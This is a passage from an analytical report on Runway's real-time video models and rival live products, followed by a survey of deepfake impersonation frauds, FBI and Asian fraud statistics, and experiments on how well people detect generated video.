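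New Atlas doubted that the protection would last. It thought governments and corporations could already obtain the technology, and said "hardware limitations don't tend to remain limitations for long". It offered no evidence beyond general experience, but the doubt was reasonable, since Runway later halved the number of GPUs behind each of its live characters, as 凤凰网科技 reported in November.

The reply also had two weaknesses that New Atlas did not mention. It assumed that the model needed the whole rack, which Runway had never said. It also treated owning the hardware as the obstacle, although customers of an online video service don't need to own the machines that run it. Once a company offers such a model to the public, a criminal needs an account and enough money for the session, and the main obstacle becomes whatever checks the company makes on users and the faces they upload.

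No outlet examined what the model would add to the tools criminals already had. PetaPixel and PhotoWorkout compared it with clip generators from Google and OpenAI, which are no use for a live call. The relevant comparison was with face-swapping software, which replaces the face in a live camera picture and was already used by fraudsters. A fully generated figure might free the criminal from performing on camera, or allow a more convincing body and background. The case for special alarm about this model depends on whether it would make scams more successful or just cheaper to run, because a danger that existing tools already pose does not justify such alarm.

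The evidence that people and technical checks would fail to spot fakes was mostly anecdotal. The New Atlas writer admitted to being fooled more often by fake videos on social media, despite being "reasonably savvy". PhotoWorkout said that detection tools struggle even with ordinary AI clips, and DevX said that they lag behind the newest models, but neither cited a test. These remarks also concern recorded clips rather than live calls. A person on a call can ask an unexpected question or tell the caller to turn sideways, which might expose a fake. But the caller can also hurry the victim, who can't replay the video or show it to somebody else before answering.

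## What has been built since the demonstration

Some of what reporters hoped for in March existed by December 2026. A generated character had answered viewers' questions on live television, and Google was selling access to worlds that users could change by typing. Runway had a live product and two newer research models, but it had not released the model it showed at GTC.

### The release status of the March model

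After the New York summit, jerrodlew wrote that real-time video was "coming soon". More than five months later, on 10 September, Runway still described text-prompted streaming as research and gave no release date. Ten days later, gen-ai.news wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether Runway would sell it as a separate product or add it to its existing platform. Runway's release notes from mid-September to 20 November list dozens of additions but no text-prompted live model.

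Runway argues for live generation on the grounds that users say the slowest part of their work is waiting for clips and then trying again. One of the autumn updates partly meets that need in another way. In Draft Mode, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 quickly makes rough takes at 480p, and the user picks one to enhance to 1080p or 4K. This is close to the workflow jerrodlew imagined after the summit. The user can't redirect a take while it plays, but someone choosing between several versions of a shot may not need to.

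Runway also argues that faster models are cheaper because they use less GPU time. This is true of finished clips, but a live session occupies its GPUs for as long as the connection lasts, including while the user decides what to type.

| Runway system | What it does | Who can use it | Stated picture | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March model | animates a still image as the user types | nobody outside Runway, as far as it has announced | "HD", no frame rate | character drifts from its source |
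| Characters | turns one image into a talking character | developers and app users | 704 × 1088, 24 fps | about two seconds to reply |
| GWM Worlds 2 | generates a world that users steer with text and camera | people who contact Runway | 720p, 24 fps, with sound | loses detail in fast turns, imperfect memory |
| Solaris | generates a clickable screen | research model, not in the autumn release notes | 720p at "interactive speeds" | text, accuracy, long sessions |

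### Runway Characters

Runway launched Characters on 9 March 2026, a week before GTC opened (Runway, 2026), so the product did not grow out of the demonstration, but it is the best evidence of what happens when people use real-time video. The researcher Yining Shi called the engine behind Characters "our first real-time model deployed in production" in an interview on Runway's website, *Bringing Runway Characters to SIGGRAPH's Biggest Stage* (Retta, 2026).

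A customer creates a character from one picture of a person, a cartoon or an animal. They choose a voice or clone one from a recording, describe the character's personality and attach documents for it to draw on. They can define actions it can take, such as opening a support ticket. Developers can add a character to a website with a single line of code, and anyone can talk to ready-made characters in Runway's app. In May, Runway (2026) described further features that let a character see the user's webcam or shared screen and join meetings on Zoom, Google Meet and Teams.

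In July, Runway demonstrated Characters at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, in a session where each team has six minutes to run its system live in front of a jury. On stage, the team photographed the next year's conference chair and within seconds had a talking character of them. This showed that a live model can animate a real person from one photograph, which was unclear from reports of the March demonstration. Anyone who combined this with a cloned voice and a video meeting would have much of what an impersonator needs.

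Kathleen Lewis, another of the researchers, told Retta that conversations could run for 30 minutes or more without degrading. If so, Characters has largely solved drift for a single face, but Runway has not published a test of this claim.

The SIGGRAPH audience was more worried about what the characters might say. People immediately imagined products for children, according to Lewis, and asked what would happen if a child got a character that reads bedtime stories to talk about something else. They also asked how certain the moderation was. Lewis replied that Runway was "actively prioritizing" this but gave no details.

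In summer 2026, Runway's product page listed Characters at two credits to start a session and two more for every six seconds. At one cent a credit, an hour-long session cost $12.02. Renting four H100s for an hour cost about $11.80 at late-November prices, which would leave Runway about 22 cents for all other costs. Runway may get its GPUs for less, but on these figures it was probably making little or no profit on Characters. Customers who plan a business around the product can't be sure the price will last.

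### What customers have done with Characters

The most detailed accounts of customers using Characters are case studies that Runway published to sell the product. They provide useful details, but Runway chose which customers to feature and which figures to highlight.

Runway's *How BBC Studios Brought a Live AI Avatar to Broadcast Television* describes a segment on *Morning Live*, a daily BBC programme. An avatar chatted with the presenters and answered viewers' gardening questions for just over six minutes, to an audience of more than a million. Andy Corp, head of product at BBC Studios, said his team had about a week from idea to broadcast. Six to eight months earlier, they had looked at interactive avatars and found them "not really usable for our needs".

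This was a harder test than a conference demonstration, because the questions came from viewers and the system had to work with a live studio's cameras and sound. To limit what could go wrong, the BBC's producers picked a narrow subject, had gardening experts on hand to correct the answers, and gave the avatar a look that nobody would mistake for a human. The presenters also told viewers that it was AI.

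Runway overstates two claims about the broadcast. It advertises six minutes of conversation "with no latency", but Corp named latency as one of the main technical challenges, and Runway itself measured a typical reply time of about two seconds. In its headline, Runway also claims that this was the first live avatar on broadcast television, but ITV's *This Morning* had put an AI presenter called Julia on air on 13 May 2025, seven months before Runway announced its avatar model. Particle.news' *ITV's 'This Morning' Trials AI Presenter Julia, Faces Technical Setbacks* reports that Julia glitched several times and crashed, and that someone had to restart the system manually during the show. The BBC broadcast may have been notable for running for six minutes without a crash.

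Corp liked the result and wanted to use avatars again, but said producers need finer control over live video because working with AI still involves a lot of trial and error. He also warned other broadcasters that some of what they build will be obsolete within six to nine months, and that AI has no equivalent of the shared technical standards that film and television rely on.

The advertising agency R/GA used Characters to make an avatar of its founder, Bob Greenberg, for the launch party of a book about the agency's history. Runway reports in another case study that the avatar answered 145 questions in 20 conversations. R/GA had tried the idea two years earlier with a different company's technology and found the result robotic. This time one developer did most of the agency's technical work on the avatar, with almost daily help from Runway.

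Runway also highlights "10 consecutive minutes" of conversation with no technical failures, which doesn't show how the rest of the 20 conversations went. It gives no count of right and wrong answers. Its main evidence of quality is a story about Greenberg's nephew, who asked the avatar to name its favourite family member. The avatar named the nephew's late father, who was Greenberg's brother, and the people present teared up. The answer fitted how Greenberg writes about his brother in the book. R/GA hopes the avatar will eventually apply Greenberg's principles to situations he never wrote about, which the party did not test.

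A name on Runway's list of customers is even weaker evidence, because a company can build with Characters without offering the result to its own customers. In May, Runway wrote that the BBC, R/GA, the AI studio Silverside and the software company Supersonik were "already building" with Characters. Supersonik sells an AI agent that demonstrates software on video calls. Two months later, *Supersonik pricing and reviews (2026)* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026) described that agent as having a synthetic voice and "no avatar". The review appeared on the website of Artisan, which sells its own AI sales agent, and Supersonik may have been working on something it had not released.

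Both documented deployments were single events with a good deal of preparation. Runway's seven-week production record is better evidence that Characters works reliably day to day. But smooth video doesn't show that a caller's problem was solved or that the service was worth what a business paid for it.

### GWM Worlds 2

Of the systems Runway has described since March, GWM Worlds 2 is the closest to the GTC demonstration. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), published on 3 September, describes it as a research preview and directs interested people to a contact form. The system generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames a second, and sessions have no fixed length.

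A session starts with a first frame and a written description of everything that should stay the same. The description covers the place, the characters and what Runway calls laws, such as how gravity works or whether the camera follows a particular person. Users then send short written actions, each with a start and end time and addressed either to one character or to the scene. Actions can include speech, and they can overlap. In one of Runway's examples, a street sweeper sweeps leaves while giving directions to a woman in a green coat. For faster play, users can assign an action they repeat, such as a sword stroke, to a key.

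Separating what lasts from what changes makes the controls much more flexible than those of an ordinary game, where programmers have to prepare every action. A player can ask for a flood or a dust storm that nobody planned. Several people can also share a session. One might direct the weather while another plays a character. But Runway broadcasts the same video to everyone, whereas most online games give each player their own view.

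Runway acknowledges the model's weaknesses. Live generation still gives a worse picture than slower generation, and shapes and textures break down when the camera turns quickly. The model's long-term memory is imperfect. It also accepts no reference pictures beyond the first frame or an opening video, so a studio can't give it drawings that show a character from every side.

For games, the bigger obstacle may be keeping track of facts, such as how much health a player has left and which doors are unlocked. Getting the most out of GWM Worlds 2 can require separate software that records the state of the world and writes new actions during play, including the lines of any character the player talks to. If conventional software keeps track of those facts, the model replaces the part of a game engine that draws the picture, and developers still have to build the rest.

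Runway also let an AI agent control a robot inside a generated world with a red flag and a blue flag. The agent reached each flag on the first attempt, and then reached the red flag followed by the blue one. This is a sensible first check that the world responds to commands consistently enough for an agent to act in it. But the three tasks were easy, and Runway did not compare the generated robot with a real one.

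### Solaris

Solaris applies live video generation to software, replacing a web page made from code with a generated screen. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) gives the example of a clothes shop in which a customer supplies a selfie and drags a shirt onto their picture to try it on. A language model determines what each click means, and the video model generates the result.

Alaluf and colleagues compared Solaris with web pages that Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, had written in code. Both systems started from the same image and received the same request, and 250 people compared recordings of the results in 30 examples:

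| Question | Preferred Solaris | Preferred the coded page | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which follows the instruction better? | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Which behaves more naturally in the scene? | 72% | 21% | 7% |

These preferences are clear, and they are the only measured comparison with an alternative that Runway has published for any of its three newer live systems. But the requests shown in the paper suit a video model. One is for objects to float upwards when clicked, and another is for the camera to pan from a lighthouse balcony to the waves below. Code that has only a flat picture to work from can't handle such requests well. Participants also watched the recordings instead of using either system. Asking people to book a hotel or fill in a form would be a fairer test of an interface, and conventional pages might well do better because generated text is still unreliable.

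Accuracy matters more in shopping than in film. Alaluf and colleagues write that for commercial or teaching purposes "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer". They currently build the first frame from real product photographs, but this doesn't guarantee that later frames will be accurate. In one of their examples, the user turns a car around and opens its bonnet, and the model has to invent the engine if the photograph shows only the outside of the car.

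Solaris also has to work with screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people. Screen readers normally rely on a page's underlying code, and a generated picture has none. Runway acknowledges this problem, and also that generating every frame still costs more than sending a prebuilt page.

### Rival live products

Google has gone further than Runway in selling interactive worlds. It announced Genie 4 in late October, at first only for selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it. A day later, Google offered it to developers, with 720p video and sound (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). Users can change a world while it runs by describing what they want, but a session lasts only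 about two minutes (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences*). So eight months after GTC, people could pay Google for something much like what Runway had demonstrated, though perhaps it didn't start as quickly.

Smaller companies have live products too. Decart's *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On* lists Lucy 2.5, which alters live video, and Oasis 3, which generates environments for testing robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Krea lets users steer its real-time video with a prompt, a sketch or a webcam. In September Visko launched Orbis, which streams 4K video and accepts new prompts as it runs, according to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026). A 4K picture has nine times as many pixels as 720p, so this would be remarkable if independent tests confirmed it. Because several companies now offer video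 that users can steer, Runway's most distinctive live product is its talking characters.

### Promised uses that still lack evidence

In a May article, Runway promised better games, teaching, workplace training and customer service. PetaPixel had suggested in March that the technology could "in theory" be used for live television, and there is now a real example of that. The evidence for the other uses is much weaker.

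None of the four customers Runway named in May is a game company, and price is one likely reason. At $12 an hour, a player who spent 20 hours talking to a generated character would cost the studio about $240, several times the price of a new game. A studio could limit the conversations or charge by subscription, but it could not simply add such a character to a game that people buy once. Google promotes Genie 4 for trying out early game ideas, which is more realistic because a designer may need only a few minutes of video and can tolerate mistakes.

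Runway called a tutor that reacts to a student "categorically more effective than a static lesson", but cited no study. Even if that is right, the benefit might come from the conversation rather than the face. To test this, researchers would have to compare a video character with a voice or text tutor that gives the same answers. For customer service, a company would have to compare how many problems callers solve with and without the video. Runway's launch announcement, May article and two case studies include no such results.

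Advertisers already use generated video, but they make it in advance. Runway Ads, which the company released in October, analyzes a brand's most successful advertisements, generates new versions and publishes the ones the brand approves. It doesn't generate a different video for each viewer as they watch, an idea PhotoWorkout raised in March. Many brands may prefer this, because they can't approve an advertisement generated live before a viewer sees it.

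Film and television producers also get much of what they want from ordinary clips. Corp said that BBC Studios had been using Runway for about a year to show what a programme idea might look like, and R/GA uses generated video daily to plan and pitch commercials. Neither use requires video that responds live. A director might well work faster with a live model, but no one has published a comparison of live models and ordinary clips on a real production.

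Robot simulation may have the strongest commercial case, because a robot's control software needs a world that reacts to each movement. Runway sells this service, which runs on GWM-1, through its sales team. Buyers need to know whether software that does well in the generated world also does well on a real robot. If the generated world makes a slippery cup too easy to grip, an engineer could choose the wrong program and discover the mistake only when the real robot drops the cup.

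## Recorded cases and statistics of live video impersonation

Fraudsters were using faked faces on video calls well before Runway's demonstration in March 2026, so the scams that reporters warned about are real. Most of the best-documented ones, however, did not need live generation. In the 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup, the criminals played a recording. The clearest example of live faking is a Hong Kong romance-scam ring that swapped its members' faces during video calls. The largest recent theft described below involved a text message and a cloned voice.

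### Three kinds of live fake

A live deepfake is one that software produces during a call, so it can respond to the other person. There are three main ways to make one.

The first method is face replacement. Software replaces a performer's face in every frame of the camera feed with somebody else's, while keeping the performer's expression and head movements. The performer talks to the victim, so the software doesn't have to handle the conversation. The body and the room are still the performer's, and the voice has to be changed separately.

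The second method animates a still image using speech, as Runway Characters does. The voice can come from a language model, so nobody has to perform, and one criminal could in principle run several calls at once.

The third kind is a scene generated from text, in which the model creates the whole picture, including the body and the background. Runway showed this kind in March, starting from a still image. It is the least convenient of the three for impersonation, because a criminal on a video call would have to type directions fast enough to keep up with the conversation and add a matching voice.

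Criminals are known to use face replacement. They also use the simpler method of playing a premade fake video into the call as if it came from a camera. The victim believes the meeting is live, but the people on screen can't react to anything. News reports tend to call both methods "deepfakes", and often use the same word for a cloned voice with no picture.

### Fake meetings

The most recent detailed case is from Singapore, where a man received a WhatsApp message in spring 2026 with the photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. The message told him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email then asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the email came with a letter of guarantee that had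 the prime minister's signature and promised repayment within 15 business days. The man also signed a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone else about the request.

He then joined a Zoom conference that appeared to include the prime minister and officials from Singapore and abroad. Fintech News Singapore reports that the hosts introduced him as a private-sector participant and that he heard briefings on the strait. Afterwards he transferred at least S$4.9 million to a company account that the criminals had specified. He later became suspicious and learned of the fraud when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May.

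Police who obtained footage of the meeting described the conference as fabricated, with some portions edited using deepfake technology (*Footage from Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation of Senior Government Officials*, 2026). *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that the speech did not match the speakers' lips, which suggested to the police that the criminals had laid false audio over pre-recorded video. The whole meeting also seemed to come from a single account, whereas people in a real conference normally each have their own (Malay Mail, 2026).

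The police findings point fairly strongly to a recording. At the end, the false prime minister personally acknowledged the victim's attendance, which might suggest live faking. But the criminals had invited the victim and knew who he was, so they could have prepared that line beforehand.

A finance director in Singapore fell for a similar scheme in March 2025. Someone posing as his company's chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp, and a supposed lawyer stressed secrecy. He joined a Zoom call with a faked version of the chief executive, among others, and sent more than US$499,000 the next day. He became suspicious when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million, and he alerted his bank. A day later, the Hong Kong police froze the US$494,000 that had reached accounts there. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025)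 attributes the impersonation to deepfake technology but doesn't establish whether the video was live.

Both schemes resemble the Arup case of January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a video conference in which everyone else was fake. The fake participants included likenesses of headquarters staff whom the employee recognised, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*. The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) to five local bank accounts, in 15 transfers according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted the British headquarters.

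The police concluded that this case did not involve a live deepfake, although people often cite it as proof that one can fool an experienced employee. Inquirer's *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M* reports that, according to Baron Chan, the officer who briefed reporters, the criminals took video and audio of their targets from YouTube and the fakes did not involve any dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, confirms that the police believed the conference was pre-recorded and that there was "actually no interaction". The false executive gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message.

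The Standard also reported that the false executive had contacted other Hong Kong staff, in some cases through one-on-one video conferences. The government's answer doesn't cover those calls. A one-on-one call would be harder to fake with a recording, so live faking may have played some part in the wider scheme, even though the police ruled it out for the meeting that led to the loss.

An impersonation that uses recorded video can last a long time. In May 2024 an employee of another company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a "fake boss", who ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million. The police believed that the criminals had again altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

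These schemes work without live video because the criminals control the meeting. The fake executive gives instructions, and the junior employee is expected to listen. The criminals can end the call before anyone asks a difficult question and continue any necessary discussion by text. Live generation would let the fake executive answer questions during the call.

### Romance fraud and face swapping

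Victims of romance scams expect to have conversations, which a recorded video can't provide. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people in a ring that had taken HK$360 million (US$46 million) from men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India, Singapore and elsewhere. Its members used software to swap their faces for those of attractive women during video calls, according to The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024).

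The Hong Kong case is the best evidence that live video fraud works, because the police described the faces as swapped during the calls. It is weaker evidence of how much the video contributed, since the victims lost their money on fake cryptocurrency trading platforms and the total covers the whole operation. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* reports that the ring operated from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit and recruited digital media graduates, who helped to build the trading platform.

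A fully generated character could change the economics of romance fraud more than those of a fake board meeting, because a romance fraud can take many calls to build trust. The Hong Kong ring needed people to sit through the calls. Software that held the conversation as well as supplying the face would remove much of that labour. None of the romance cases described here involved such software, so the concern is about future fraud.

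In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping programme to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The sum involved was HK$200,000. The government called it the first detected case involving AI face-swapping and said the police had found it through their own intelligence work.

Criminals can also deceive people on a live video call by wearing a costume. Hang Seng Bank's *FMLIT Publicity Materials for Q4 2025* (2025) describes a postgraduate student in Hong Kong who lost more than HK$1 million. According to the bank, the student became less wary after seeing a police uniform and an officer's number. The impostor did not need to look like a particular officer, since the student had no real officer's face to compare with the one on screen.

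### False job applicants

An impersonator on a video call may want a job rather than a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips don't quite match the voice. Sometimes the interviewer hears a cough or sneeze that doesn't match the video.

The FBI attributes these mismatches to "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes", so the person on camera may be real, with a voice that is altered or someone else's. The interviews are good evidence of live impersonation, but they may not have involved live video generation.

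Employment complaints that mentioned AI numbered 691 in 2025, with reported losses of almost $13 million. The FBI thinks false applicants usually aim to get into private computer networks, so the direct losses probably understate the damage. It also identified dozens of companies that had complained about North Korean IT workers, whom their government reportedly sends abroad to get remote jobs and raise money for its weapons programme. The FBI doesn't mention faked video in its account of those cases.

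### Large thefts without faked video

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received what looked like a WhatsApp message from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini had his finance department send €95 million ($108 million) abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

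Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter, who said the criminals had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, and the authorities recovered about €53 million. The report mentions no video, but the sum stolen was about four times what Arup lost.

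In April the chief executive of a company in Singapore took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of its headquarters, who told him to take charge of an acquisition. Fintech News Singapore reports that the company transferred US$36.3 million in five days. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation FRONTIER+ III* (2026) lists the case as business email compromise, a category of fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay them.

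Headlines and police summaries can make a voice fraud look like a video fraud. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that Hong Kong's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost the victim HK$145 million and used "deepfake technology" to impersonate an acquaintance. Lo's *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week* describes what appears to be the same case in more detail. A merchant buying cryptocurrency mining equipment received WhatsApp voice messages that seemed to come from the seller's financial manager, and apparently never saw a face.

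Two cases from 2026 suggest that impersonators may not need to fake even a voice, because a message from the right account can be as persuasive as a good imitation. A businessman in Hong Kong lost more than HK$10 million after receiving a faked voice message from his father. A financial manager lost HK$12.2 million by following instructions from a supervisor's hijacked WhatsApp account, according to The Standard's *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge 154% to 2,020*.

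These thefts weaken, but don't refute, the argument that live video would give criminals a power they lack. A gang can already steal tens of millions from a company with much simpler tools. But people who have learned to distrust a voice may ask to see a face, which would give criminals more reason to fake one.

### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it labelled "AI related", with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4 per cent of the losses in all of that year's complaints, which AARP, the American organisation for older people, puts at more than $20.9 billion.

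The label is very broad, applying whenever the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI's examples include emails written by a chatbot, fake social media profiles, cloned voices and celebrity videos. A complaint about a bogus investment scheme that promised profits from AI trading would seem to count too, even if the criminals used no AI.

The following table compares the AI-related losses with all reported losses for the kinds of fraud in which impersonation matters most. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's totals.

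| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI mentions fake endorsements on social media and in video calls but doesn't separate the two, and recorded endorsements don't require live impersonation. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, accounts for only 135 complaints, some of which will have involved only a well-written email.

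Victims reported losing $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. This is the closest thing to a separate figure for voice cloning, and there is no equivalent for live or recorded video.

The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, but the types in its AI table add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. Its AI totals are higher by roughly 8,900 complaints and $95 million, so the figures for individual types may be too low.

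A more serious problem is that victims can only report what they noticed. The FBI believes that many people who lose money to investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. This matters especially for live video, because victims are less likely to mention a fake if it is convincing. For example, someone who never learns that an online partner's face was fake will describe an ordinary romance scam.

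The Consumer Federation of America has tried to account for unreported crimes. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in 2025. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, roughly the same ratio as for online crime overall. If the federation simply applied the same multiplier to both, its estimate assumes that people report AI-related fraud as often as any other kind. The estimate also keeps the FBI's broad definition, so it doesn't show how much of the fraud involved live video.

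### Figures from Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's police count deepfake fraud separately. The Hong Kong government reported three cases related to deepfakes in 2024. Ma's *Scam cases up by 11.7% in Hong Kong* gives a total of 44,480 scams in the city that year, so deepfakes featured in about one in 15,000.

The count can understate the number of victims, because a single case can have many. From the government's description, the three cases appear to be the Arup theft, the "fake boss" case of May 2024 and the romance ring. Together they involved about HK$560 million, so deepfake fraud in Hong Kong was rare but very expensive. Only the romance ring is known to have used live video.

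The police keep a separate count of faked clips of officials and celebrities that circulate online. They had found 21 by the end of May 2024 and had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. Separating these clips from fraud cases is useful, but the fraud count still combines live video with recordings played into a call.

In the question that prompted the government's 2024 answer, the legislator cited a study that had found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. The police had received three cases since the start of 2023. These figures could both be right if they were counts of different things. Companies that sell identity checks often publish such studies, and may count every suspicious selfie that their software rejects, whether or not anyone lost money. They also gain customers when the threat looks large. A tenfold rise also doesn't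 show how many scams occurred unless the starting number is known.

Overall fraud has recently fallen in both cities. Hong Kong recorded 43,212 cases in 2025, down 2.9 per cent, with losses of HK$8.1 billion, according to RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, down 14.4 per cent from a year earlier, and losses of S$410.6 million, down 17.9 per cent. Better policing could hide a growing problem with deepfakes, but these totals show no sign of the sudden surge that some reporters feared.

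Losses from business email compromise in Singapore nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million a year earlier to S$57.3 million, and the police list "digital manipulation" among the methods used. This is weak evidence of a boom in deepfakes, because a single case may account for the whole increase. One company lost US$36.3 million in April, or about S$46 million at the exchange rate the police used that spring. If the police included that loss in this category, it accounts for about 80 per cent of the total, and losses from all other cases fell to about S$11 million. The number of cases rose from 156 to 262, but the police don't say how many involved a faked face or voice.

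### Misuse of Runway's models

None of these cases is known to have involved one of Runway's real-time models. The police did not name any software in their statements on the Arup theft and the two Singapore meetings. The dates rule out the Arup theft, the romance ring and the Singapore call of March 2025, which all came before Runway announced its first real-time models in December 2025.

The fake meeting with Singapore's prime minister took place after Runway launched Characters, but it showed signs of pre-recorded video with a new soundtrack, which suggests simpler tools. Runway has still not announced a release of the model it showed at GTC.

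A half-hour call with Characters costs about $6, which would not deter a gang that hopes to take millions from one victim. The FBI's latest figures can't show whether anyone has tried to use Characters for this kind of fraud, because they cover 2025, before it went on sale. Next year's report will cover 2026, but its AI label applies to any complaint that mentions AI and won't identify the product used.

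## Experiments on whether people can recognise generated video

Fraud figures leave out the fakes that victims never notice, whereas experiments can count missed fakes because the researchers know which clips are fake. In these experiments, people usually do better than guessing but still miss many fakes. However, nearly all of the experiments use short recordings, and very few involve people talking to a live fake.

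### Runway's test of Gen-4.5

On 22 January 2026, two months before the GTC demonstration, Runway published a test of Gen-4.5's image-to-video mode. Germanidis told The Information that the company devised the test when its employees began having trouble telling the model's clips from real footage.

In *The Turing Reel*, Runway took real videos from Filmpac, a stock footage library, in five categories: faces, full-body movement, animals, nature and urban scenes. Gen-4.5 generated a continuation from the first frame of each video. Runway then cut the real and generated clips to five seconds and matched their resolution. Each of 1,043 participants saw ten real clips and ten generated ones in random order, and judged each clip after watching for up to ten seconds.

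Participants judged 57.1 per cent of clips correctly, or 11.4 out of 20, compared with the ten expected from guessing. Someone who knew the answer for one clip in seven and guessed the rest would get the same score. Participants made more than 20,000 judgments in total, so luck can't explain the difference from 50 per cent, and people could see something slightly wrong with the generated clips.

Runway's headline claim that fewer than 10 per cent of people could tell the difference is weaker than it sounds, because the company counted only the 99 participants (9.5 per cent) who got at least 15 clips right. A person who judges 65 per cent of clips correctly in the long run would reach that score on such a short test only about a quarter of the time. If all participants had been equally skilled, with a 57.1 per cent chance of judging each clip correctly, about 8 per cent would still have reached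 it, so the test gives little sign of a separate group of skilled viewers.

Accuracy also varied with what the clips showed. Participants were right on 58 to 65 per cent of clips showing people, but on fewer than half (45 to 47 per cent) of those showing animals or architecture. The figures for people, which are higher than the overall average, are the relevant ones for impersonation.

Runway generated each clip once and kept the result, which was fair and makes the test more like a live stream. But Runway also chose the source videos. It picked them as examples of what people often want to generate, but they may show subjects that its model handles well. Video from the March model might have been easier to recognise as generated, since live generation gives a worse picture.

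### Independent tests

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, cite an earlier meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024), covering 56 papers, as evidence that people perform close to chance at recognising fake video. How well people do depends heavily on the quality of the fake. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* describes an older experiment in which people spotted 71 per cent of lower-quality deepfakes but only 24 per cent of high-quality ones.

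Shykula and colleagues tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Each session had 30 silent five-second clips, which the volunteers could replay up to ten times. Some clips came from two older collections of deepfakes, and the rest from a new collection showing people speaking in public, made with seven recent video models. The volunteers spotted 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in the older collections, but only 52.6 per cent of those in the new one.

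The subtitle of their paper, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates this result. The volunteers could still tell real clips from generated ones to some extent. They called only 24 per cent of the real clips in the new collection fake, less than half the rate for generated clips. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about the same.

The subtitle was accurate for one model, LTX 2.3. When it animated the first frame of a real video, the volunteers called 25.2 per cent of the results fake, almost exactly the rate for real clips. The version tested was distilled, meaning trained to work in fewer passes, so distillation doesn't necessarily leave faults that people can see. But it was an ordinary clip model that took about three minutes per video, so the result doesn't extend to the drift that builds up in a live stream.

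Starting from a real picture also made the fakes from another model, Wan 2.2, harder to spot. The volunteers caught 52.1 per cent of its clips made from text alone and 33.6 per cent of those made from a real first frame. A third model showed no such effect. An impersonator would normally start from a real photograph, so the lower figures are more worrying.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested videos of a different kind, showing wars, disasters, official briefings and other public events. They trained 20 students to use the review system and collected 53,550 judgments. The reviewers recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated clips overall, ranging from 40.7 per cent of those made by ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to 75.8 per cent of those made by the open model OmniWeaving.

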